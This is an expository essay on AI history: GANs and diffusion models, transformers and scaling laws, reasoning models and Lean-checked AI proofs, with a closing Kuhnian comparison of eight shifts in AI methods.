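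The best discriminator's output for an image, D, depends on how common that image is among real and generated images. Suppose an image has a probability density of 0.3 among real images and 0.1 among generated ones. It contributes 0.3 log D + 0.1 log(1 − D) to V, which is largest when D = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The general formula is p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the densities among real and generated images. An output above 0.5 means that the generator makes such images too rarely. When the two densities are equal for every image, D is always 0.5 and the generator cannot improve. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with the best discriminator, V reaches its lowest value, −log 4, only when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data exactly, though the proof assumed networks of unlimited capacity.

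Goodfellow told The Batch, in *Ian Goodfellow*, that the first photographs GANs generated were "an exciting, new kind of crap". In 2016, LeCun called GANs and their variations "the most interesting idea in the last 10 years in ML", according to KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview*. He thought that the discriminator, which needs no labels, would learn features useful for other tasks. He also liked that people could do arithmetic with the generator's input numbers. For example, the numbers for a man with glasses, minus those for a man without glasses, plus those for a woman without glasses, produced a woman with glasses.

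### Unstable training and mode collapse

If the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, the generator stops learning. Early in training, the discriminator's estimate D of the probability that an image is real may be 0.01 for every generated image. Doubling D to 0.02 changes the generator's original objective, log(1 − D), by only about 0.01, so the generator gets almost no signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D instead, which changes by 0.69. This helped, but the two networks still had to improve at about the same rate.

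Mode collapse means that the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Suppose that half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, and that the generator makes better dogs than cats. It may end up making only dogs. The discriminator then learns to give a dog picture a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 of being real, because dogs make up half the real pictures and all the generated ones. It would give a cat a probability of 1, but the generator gets feedback only on the images it makes. If it happens to make a passable cat, it may switch to making only cats, and the cycle starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues foresaw this problem and called it "the Helvetica scenario".

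Researchers later measured this with pictures that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 possible combinations. DCGAN, an influential convolutional GAN from 2015, produced only 99 of them.

### Scoring generated images

Researchers had no good way to measure progress in GANs, because a generated image has no correct answer to compare it with. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used a statistical estimate that they admitted worked badly for images. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) identified unstable training and the lack of a proper measure as the two things holding GANs back, and introduced the Inception Score. The score uses Inception, a network trained on ImageNet's categories. A generator scores well if Inception classifies each image confidently and the images cover many categories, so a generator that made only one perfect picture per category would also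 score well.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the measure that most researchers adopted, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It runs real and generated images through Inception and compares the averages and the spread of the network's internal features. For a single feature, the distance is

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If the real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 4 and 1, the distance is (5 − 4)² + (2 − 1)² = 2. If the generated images all have the value 5, the averages match but the distance is (2 − 0)² = 4. Lower scores are better, so FID penalises a lack of variety.

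### Repairs: Wasserstein loss, progressive growing and StyleGAN

Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou explained the missing signal with a simple case in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017), in which all the real data lie on one line and all the generated data on a parallel line. A perfect discriminator can separate the two however close they are. The quantity that the original GAN minimises is therefore the same whether the lines are a metre or a millimetre apart, and drops to zero only if they coincide, so it provides no signal during training that the lines are getting closer.

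They replaced it with the "earth mover's" or Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to shift one pile of earth into the shape of another. For the parallel lines, this distance is the gap between them, so any small improvement reduces it. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator gives a score instead of a probability, and the program limits how sharply the score can change between similar images. Arjovsky and colleagues did this by keeping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Their report that the method cured the main training problems was too optimistic. A later version with a better limit produced 959 of the 1,000 digit combinations.

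*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training method that starts with tiny images and adds layers to both networks as training goes on, so the generator learns the overall arrangement of a face before its details. This made training faster and more stable, and produced faces 1,024 pixels wide.

StyleGAN, which the same group at Nvidia presented in 2018, starts every image from the same learned grid and uses the random numbers to adjust each layer of the generator, whereas they normally go in at the first layer. Early layers therefore control things like the pose of a head, and later ones the colour of its hair. On a new collection of 70,000 photographs of faces, its FID was 4.40, compared with 8.04 for progressive growing, according to *Generation and Simulation of Yeast Microscopy Imagery with Deep Learning*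 (2021). *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) credits the new design with an improvement of almost 20% over a conventional generator, and the rest of the gain came from better training.

### How diffusion models work

Diffusion models are almost as old as GANs. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea from physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). They slowly destroyed the structure in data by adding noise, then trained a model to reverse the process. The method attracted much more interest after *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images.

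In the 2020 version, the network learns to predict the noise in an image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the training program multiplies the image by 0.8, multiplies random noise by 0.6, and adds the two. If the noise for this pixel is −1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. The network receives the whole noisy image and the noise level. If it predicts noise of −0.9 for this pixel, the error is (−0.9 + 1)² = 0.01. Training repeats this with different images and amounts of noise.

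To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. The 2020 model took 1,000 steps. Removing all the noise in one step would produce a blur, because pure noise could become a cat or a ship, and the prediction with the smallest average error is an average of every possible picture. Removing it gradually settles the rough layout first, which makes later predictions sharper.

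Training a diffusion model is more stable than training a GAN because the program records the noise it adds, which gives the network a fixed target. Diffusion training also discourages mode collapse because the network has to remove noise from every training picture, so a model that ignored cats would do badly on all the cat pictures.

### The 2021 comparison

At the start of 2021, GANs still had the best scores on most image-generation benchmarks. Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI, in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), thought there were two reasons. Researchers had spent years refining GAN designs, and a GAN could trade some variety for more convincing images. Dhariwal and Nichol gave diffusion models both advantages. They tested many designs and adopted a building block from BigGAN, a leading GAN.

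They also introduced "classifier guidance", in which a second network, trained to recognise ImageNet's categories in noisy pictures, nudges each denoising step towards the chosen category. Stronger guidance makes the images more typical and less varied.

The table gives their results. Recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model can generate, so it measures variety.

| Images | GAN | GAN's FID | GAN's recall | Diffusion FID | Diffusion recall |
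|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 0.35 | 2.97 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 256 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.28 | 4.59 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 512 pixels | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 0.29 | 7.72 | 0.42 |
| Bedrooms, 256 pixels | StyleGAN | 2.35 | 0.48 | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Horses, 256 pixels | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 0.48 | 2.57 | 0.55 |
| Cats, 256 pixels | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 0.43 | 5.57 | 0.52 |

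The diffusion models had the best score in every row, though some of the margins are small. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, another GAN, LOGAN, had already reached 3.36. On ImageNet's larger images, the diffusion model needed guidance to beat BigGAN-deep. Without it, the model scored 10.94 at 256 pixels. BigGAN-deep's individual images were slightly more realistic at that size, as measured by precision (0.87 against 0.82). The diffusion model's clearest advantage was variety. For example, it could produce single flamingos and close-ups of ostrich heads, which were missing from BigGAN-deep's images.

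The diffusion models were much slower than GANs. The ImageNet results took 250 steps per image, each a full run of the network, while a GAN needs one run. With 25 steps, the model still beat BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels, with an FID of 5.44.

### Why researchers switched

*Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models as having replaced GANs as "the dominant paradigm" for high-quality generation, and gives three practical reasons: stable training, good coverage of the data, and easy control of the output. Stable training made it less risky to build very large models, such as the 12-billion-weight image generator FLUX.1. In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, Goodfellow thought GANs had lost their lead largely because it was difficult to train a second network inside the training of the first.

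People wanted to control the pictures by describing them in words. In the usual method, "classifier-free guidance", the program predicts the noise once with the caption and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. If the prediction for a pixel is 0.3 with the caption and 0.2 without it, and the strength is 5, the program uses 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. This method needs captions, which are plentiful on the web, but no classifier.

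Diffusion models displaced GANs, but the change hardly fits Kuhn's account of a crisis. GAN researchers complained about unstable training from the beginning, yet GANs' scores were still improving when diffusion models overtook them. The standard of success did not change either, since diffusion models beat GANs on FID, a measure devised for GANs. Both methods also trained deep networks by backpropagation on the same datasets. The shift looks more like a change of technique within deep learning than a change in its assumptions.

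### Adversarial training after GANs

Researchers kept the discriminator for other jobs. For instance, it can keep a photograph realistic during editing, according to a perspective in Communications of the ACM. The discriminator also became part of many diffusion systems.

Stable Diffusion grew out of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which reduced the computation diffusion needs by running it on a compressed version of the image. The network that compresses and restores images was trained partly with a discriminator, because comparing pixels alone produces blur. If a pixel in a cat's fur is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), restoring it as grey (0.5) always gives a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25, while guessing black or white gives 0.5 on average. Pixel error therefore favours grey, but a discriminator can learn that real fur doesn't look like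 that.

The same problem appears when developers try to cut the number of steps. In distillation, they train a "student" model to do in a few steps what a "teacher" model does in many. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) trained the student both to copy the teacher and to fool a discriminator, and produced good images in one to four steps. *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) reports that people rated SD3-Turbo's four-step images as highly as its teacher's 50-step images, though SD3-Turbo followed the prompt slightly less well. But *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that a discriminator alone does not make the student cover everything the teacher can produce.

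In late 2025, *Adversarial Flow Models* noted that many of the best few-step generators still used adversarial training for their final refinement. Some researchers want to drop it because a second network complicates training, and *TwinFlow* (2025) proposes a substitute. By contrast, *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) started from the weights of SDXL, a large diffusion model, and trained it with only an adversarial loss. The resulting model generates an image in one step and has a better FID than the original has with many steps. It trains and runs as a GAN, but it starts with what a diffusion model has learned.

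A discriminator can also improve models that still generate images in many steps. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one to fine-tune a trained flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model. Its FID on ImageNet fell from 8.26 to 3.63 without guidance, and from 2.06 to 1.53 with guidance.

Researchers still use FID, but it has become a weaker test. The record for one-step generation on ImageNet at 256 pixels fell to 1.29 in May 2026, according to *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026), compared with Dhariwal and Nichol's 4.59 in 250 steps. Some developers now train models directly to reduce the kind of distance FID measures, so a good score partly reflects that training. *AdvFD* (2026) therefore also measures distances with five networks besides Inception.

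### R3GAN and the case for a simpler GAN

By 2025, GANs had a reputation for needing many poorly understood tricks. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) that this reputation was out of date. In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator may separate real from generated images with a single boundary, and the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past it. In their model, R3GAN, the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one and judges which is more realistic, so the generator can't succeed this way. Separate penalties also keep the discriminator's output from changing too sharply around real images and around generated ones.

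Small networks with both penalties produced 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations when trained with the classic loss and all 1,000 with the new one. The more stable training let the team remove StyleGAN2's special features and use a modern convolutional design. On faces at 256 pixels, R3GAN's FID was 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that took 200 steps. On ImageNet at 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in one step, slightly better than the 2.23 that the diffusion model EDM reached in 79 steps.

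These results show that much of the GAN's bad reputation came from old designs, but not that the field was wrong to switch. The diffusion models in the comparison were several years old, R3GAN's ImageNet pictures were still slightly less varied than theirs, and Huang and colleagues had not tested R3GAN on large ImageNet pictures or on generating images from text. R3GAN may suit smaller jobs. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used it to generate pictures of embryos, which had few training images.

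### Image and video systems in 2026

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a typical current design. A language model that can also read images turns the user's request into numbers. A compressor shrinks a picture's width and height by a factor of 16, so 2,048 by 2,048 pixels become a grid of 128 by 128. A diffusion transformer, which uses a transformer instead of convolutions, removes the noise from that grid, and the compressor's other half turns the grid back into a picture.

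Alibaba trained the system on small images first and larger ones later, much as in progressive growing. It then used reinforcement learning with reward models for qualities such as attractiveness and following instructions, as developers of language models had done earlier. Alibaba had announced a successor, Qwen Image 3.0, by October 2026, when *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cited it. Some newer research models work directly on pixels and need no compressor, which would remove one of the remaining uses for a discriminator.

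Video generators also use diffusion transformers, but they have to keep the frames consistent. If every patch of every frame attends to every other, doubling the number of frames quadruples the attention computation. Mao and colleagues say that large models can take minutes to make one clip on data-centre hardware. This makes reducing the number of denoising steps more valuable for video than for still images, and developers have used adversarial training to produce a video generator that needs only one step.

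Diffusion models have competition too. OpenAI said that the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 was an autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text.

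## Large language models: text prediction, scaling and the return of older methods

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. Speech recognisers were already predicting words in the 1980s, to choose between words that sounded alike. The newer models use a much larger neural network, called a transformer, and learn from far more text. Since 2024, developers have brought back methods from the earlier cases. They train language models by trial and reward, as DeepMind trained AlphaGo, and let them work through several approaches before answering. Some models write mathematical proofs that a rule-based program checks.

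### Predicting the next word

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are common words and parts of words. During training, the model predicts each token of a passage from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty. This is self-supervised learning, so nobody has to label the text. To write, the program picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

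The speech researchers counted which words followed which, but as sequences get longer there is soon too little data to count. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows a million pairs and a billion three-word sequences, and most longer sequences in a new text will not have appeared before. A neural network turns words into lists of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists, so what it learns about "ship" partly applies to "boat".

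Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Dhar reports a conjecture that predicting the next word was a lucky choice of task, because free examples were plentiful and doing it well required a model to learn a great deal about the world. His example is the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small". Early versions of ChatGPT took "it" to mean the trophy, and later versions correctly chose the suitcase.

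### Attention and the transformer

Before 2017, the best translation programs used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary. Each step had to wait for the previous one, so these networks made poor use of graphics processors. They also had trouble connecting words that were far apart. Researchers had eased this problem by adding "attention", which let the program draw directly on particular words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the recurrent network.

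A transformer computes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the words it is allowed to use. The better a key matches, the more of that key's value the transformer takes.

In the sentence "Rivers have banks", the word "banks" on its own could mean the sides of a river or places that lend money. If the query for "banks" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the key for "Rivers" is (2, 2, 1, 0), the program multiplies them number by number and adds the results: 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 6. It then divides by the square root of the number of entries in each list, √4 = 2, which gives 3. To turn such scores into weights that add up to 1, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

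| Word | Key | Match with the query for "banks" | Score (match ÷ 2) | e to the power of the score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | (2, 2, 1, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.84 |
| have | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| banks | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.11 |

Finally, the program adds up the values in proportion to these weights. Suppose one number in each value measures how strongly the word suggests water: 1 for "Rivers", 0 for "have" and 0.5 for "banks". The result for "banks" is 0.84 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.90, so the next layer receives a version of "banks" that strongly suggests water. In a real network, training determines all these numbers, and few of them have a meaning anyone could name.

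For all the words at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query, and "softmax" is the step that turns scores into weights. Without the division by √d, long lists would produce very large scores and one word would take nearly all the weight. Backpropagation would then have little signal to work with.

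When a transformer writes text, it processes each word using only that word and the words before it. In the example, it could use "Rivers" but not "banks" when processing "have". Without this restriction, the model could copy the next word during training. The original transformer ran eight sets of queries, keys and values in parallel in each layer, and Vaswani and colleagues found that different sets learned to do different jobs, many of them related to sentence structure. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model also adds numbers that mark each word's position.

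The program can compare all the words at once, which suits graphics processors. But, as with video, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons, so long texts take a lot of computation.

On a standard test of English-to-German translation, the large version of the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined. The small version scored 27.3 after 12 hours of training on eight graphics processors, with about one twenty-third of the compute used for the earlier combination. Recurrent networks had been improving until then, so there was no crisis, and the transformer beat the earlier results on an existing benchmark. It also reused backpropagation, dropout and the simple units of AlexNet.

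### Scaling laws

A faster design was worth more if larger networks kept getting better. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, its training text or its compute grows. The relation is a power law. For compute, it is roughly

error ∝ compute^−0.05

where the error is the average penalty per token. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89, a reduction of 11%. If the error was 2.0, it falls to 1.78. An average penalty of 2.0 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.5%, and 1.78 corresponds to about 17%. Another tenfold increase brings the error down to 1.59. Halving it would take about a million times the compute.

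The improvement is small for the compute required, but it is predictable. A developer could train several small models and extrapolate from their results to estimate how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying for it. It was less clear how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A model a quarter of the size of DeepMind's largest outperformed it when trained with about the same compute on more than four times as much text.

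The law concerns prediction error, but people want language models for their useful skills. Dhar writes that models should continue to improve with scale *if* predicting text is a good proxy for general intelligence. Useful skills improve much less smoothly than prediction error does. Some hardly improve over a long stretch of the curve and then improve quickly.

### GPT-3 and tasks without training

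OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many weights as its predecessor. It could do a task from a description and a few examples in its input, a method called few-shot prompting. To get a French translation, a user could type three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word alone. The model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights.

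GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions on a trivia benchmark this way, more than the best comparable model trained specially for the task. It added two-digit numbers perfectly and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but under 10% of five-digit ones. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On a mixed set of language tasks, it scored well below the best specially trained systems.

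In 2020, specialist systems were often still better than a large language model at a given task. But researchers were surprised that one model could do many different tasks at all, because teams normally trained a separate model for each. Training on people's ratings then made large language models much better at doing what users asked.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By 2024, developers had a way to improve models other than making them larger. OpenAI's o1, released that September, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on problems, which made reasoning that led to good answers more likely. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to choose moves in much the same way.

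DeepSeek published more detail about how it trained R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without human examples. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks each final answer. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If the model always solves a problem, the differences are zero and it learns nothing from that problem. As training went on, R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer and it began to revisit earlier steps. Its score on a competition for strong American school students rose from about 16% to 71%.

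Models also do better when they reason more before answering. In OpenAI's own tests on that competition, GPT-4o, which had no such training, solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, 83% when a program took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when another model picked the best of 1,000. Search had similarly made AlphaGo Zero far stronger than its network alone.

A reasoning model's process loosely resembles search. Deep Blue's programmers specified which positions to examine, and alpha-beta pruning guaranteed the same answer as a full search to the same depth. A reasoning model only writes more text, in which it may try one approach, find a contradiction and start another, but it has no list of the alternatives and may overlook the right one.

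Google combined these methods for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. According to a company statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google trained a version of Gemini with reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, then gave it more thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Google's and OpenAI's models both reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language.

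### Tools and the proof checker Lean

Language models can also use ordinary programs. The developer describes the available tools, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the text. A model that gets five-digit sums wrong can then use a calculator. Nguyen says such combinations recover some of the predictability and explainability of symbolic AI.

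Lean is the most striking example, because it belongs to the logical tradition that neural networks were supposed to have replaced. It is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean turns whatever commands the writer uses into an explicit proof and passes it to a small program called the kernel, which checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Other programs can check the same proof independently, so a reader doesn't have to trust the person or program that wrote it.

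In a 2026 talk, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gave an example of how it checks a proof. A number is odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*, so to prove that 3 is odd, a writer has to supply *k*. Lean rejects the proof if the writer supplies 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is not 3, and accepts it if the writer supplies 1.

This arrangement suits a language model, which can write a convincing argument with a mistake in it. The model can guess freely because a wrong guess wastes only time. The same check can also provide the reward in training, since Lean determines whether a proof succeeded as firmly as the rules of Go determine who won. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (Avigad, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof used reinforcement learning in this way and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad. In May 2026, a later version settled nine problems left by the Hungarian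 mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote all its proofs in Lean, according to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

### The Unique Games proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. The papers included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture is about puzzles in which every item needs a colour and every rule links two items. The rules are "unique", meaning that the colour of one item determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by trying each colour for the first item and following the consequences. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which only 1% can. This means that no fast method exists unless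 one exists for a huge class of problems that computer scientists think have none.

Many practical questions depend on the conjecture. One is how to split a network's members into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof settles the difficulty of a set of such problems.

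Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours in September. The AI proof came with a Lean-checked version. According to Aaronson, hardly anybody seemed to have understood any of the new proofs the day after the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She called its central construction a "completely new bizarre code" and had expected a more natural one to work.

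The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute per result as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. A method that fails nine times out of ten is useful only if somebody can tell the successes from the failures, and Lean does that with little effort. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had included Lean code.

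### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to check that the formal statement means what the paper says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The code looks right, but the formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of this false statement, but it would accept a proof of a true statement weaker than the one in the paper.

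In the October release, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proved a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code covered only a corollary.

The difficulty of checking a formal statement depends on its definitions. The release also included a theorem about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a carefully checked definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the theorem. Mathlib contains more than 200,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. Like XCON's rules, these theorems are knowledge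 that people wrote down by hand, but they don't go out of date as a list of computer parts does.

Many mathematicians want more than correctness. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, said several of the papers in his area were too vague to check. It also reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, reorganised the site to draw attention to why results are true. In Kuhn's terms, this looks like a dispute over the standard of success, though more among mathematicians than among AI researchers.

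### A new paradigm or more deep learning?

Dhar argues that pre-trained models brought a new paradigm because they have a wider scope than earlier models. A hospital that wanted to predict pneumonia used to train a model on its own patients, and the model might not work in the next town. A pre-trained model combines what its training text contains about pneumonia, other diseases and other subjects, so it can serve many uses. Dhar thinks this has turned AI from a collection of applications into a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Pre-trained models have also changed the daily work of language researchers. A team that would once have collected examples and trained a program to summarise reports may now begin by writing instructions for an existing model.

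Others see a single line of development. Avigad quotes the leading neural network researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who count only two paradigms in AI, one inspired by logic and the other by the brain. On that count, AlexNet and GPT-3 belong to the same paradigm. Nguyen also treats language models as deep learning, and their tools as a recent addition to it. The technical history favours this view, because the transformer was a better network for an existing task, and the scaling laws gave researchers reason to do more of what they were already doing. Even Dhar expects the current paradigm to "accommodate others that address its shortcomings", which sounds more like addition than replacement.

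The single line describes AI as a whole better. Dhar's account is better for specialists in translation, summarising or question answering, who had separate methods before one kind of model took over most of their tasks. Neither account has an obvious place for Lean. Avigad, a logician, recalls that the rise of machine learning felt like an "existential threat" to people in his field, but the strongest mathematical results of 2026 combine machine learning with logic.

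### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the basic approach is wrong, although enthusiasts for scaling often cite his 2019 essay in support. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models imitate people instead of learning from experience. A model trained on text learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what will happen next and finds out if it was wrong. He also doesn't count predicting words as a goal, because the predictions change nothing in the world. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so it doesn't learn from the results of what it does.

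Patel replied that imitation and experience work together. Text gives a model a starting point, and reinforcement learning then improves it against real results. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the related point that animals are born already equipped by evolution, and he compared training on text to a crude version of evolution.

Go offers evidence both for and against training on human data. Human games gave AlphaGo a good start, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it without them. No language model has similarly succeeded without human data. Even R1-Zero started from a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing.

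The mathematical results weaken the claim that these systems only imitate. Moshkovitz's reaction suggests that the Unique Games construction was not copied from anything specialists had written. But Sutton had anticipated this kind of example. When Patel raised the Olympiad results, Sutton answered that mathematics is a matter of computation, with a definite goal, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. A model can get reliable feedback from a proof checker millions of times, which isn't possible in a hospital or on a building site.

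## What the eight cases have in common and where they differ

The table applies the five tests to each of the eight cases. Each verdict is about the researchers who worked on that problem, not AI as a whole.

| Case | Did one approach dominate before? | Was there a crisis? | Did the standard of success change? | Did researchers drop the old approach? | What carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
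| Expert systems to machine learning | In business, yes; in research, less so | Partly | Yes, under pressure from funders | Yes, though businesses kept it | Rule engines, product configurators |
| Speech: rules to statistics | No, both existed side by side | No | Yes, to word error rate | Yes, quickly | Beam search, pronunciation dictionaries |
| Chess: selective search to Deep Blue | Yes, search of some kind throughout | No | No | For a time; engines are selective again | Alpha-beta pruning |
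| Watson and AlphaGo | In Go, yes; in question answering, unclear | No | No | Only hand-designed Go features | Tree search, hand-written language rules |
| Vision: designed features to convolutional networks | Yes | No | Partly; insight into vision counted for less | Yes, within a year or two | Datasets, contests, scoring |
| ImageNet and mass labelling | No, labelling was not a rival method | No | No | No | Voting, and labels in new forms |
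| Images: GANs to diffusion models | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Discriminators, the FID score |
| Language: single-task models to large language models | Yes, within particular tasks | No | Partly; breadth counts for more | Yes, for most tasks | Attention, reinforcement learning, proof checkers |

Only expert systems came close to a crisis, and commercial troubles caused much of it. In the other cases, the old method was usually still improving when a new one overtook it. Error rates with hand-designed image features had fallen in the year before AlexNet, and both GANs and recurrent networks were improving until their replacements arrived. Kuhn thought revolutions without a crisis were rare, but they are the usual kind in AI, if these changes are revolutions at all.

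The standard of success changed completely in only two cases, and both changes began when DARPA started to fund measurable accuracy instead of promising ideas in the late 1980s. Later winners, from AlexNet to diffusion models, beat their rivals on tests that the rivals were already using. This helps explain why the losing side gave in so quickly, and it makes these later changes unlike Kuhn's revolutions, in which the two sides disagree about what counts as a good answer.

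### Dominance changed hands, but the methods were old

Rules, search and neural networks all date from the 1950s or earlier. Popular histories present them in that order, which describes when each was most prominent. At the 1956 workshop that gave AI its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by applying rules of logic and searching for a proof, with rules of thumb to avoid trying every possibility. Samuel's checkers program combined search with learning in the same decade, and Rosenblatt published his perceptron in 1958. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of artificial neurons in 1943, six years before Shannon presented his chess paper.

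The later cases include real inventions such as GANs and transformers, but these were still neural networks trained by backpropagation. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* reports that in 2022 Karpathy compared LeCun's 1989 digit reader with current practice and concluded that, apart from the size of the networks, "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level".

A method could exist for decades before it dominated any field. Hidden Markov models took about twenty years to become dominant, and convolutional networks took just as long after they first recognized digits. Faster computers, more data and a public contest made both methods dominant.

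### Kuhnian succession

Dhar's four paradigms and Cristianini's change of success stories are both versions of the view that one paradigm replaced another. The best evidence for this view comes from speech recognition in the late 1980s and image recognition after 2012. In each field, specialists gave up methods they had spent years on. They also gave up something they had valued, which was an account of how people speak in the first case and an insight into how vision could work in the second. Both fields had specialist communities of the kind Kuhn had in mind.

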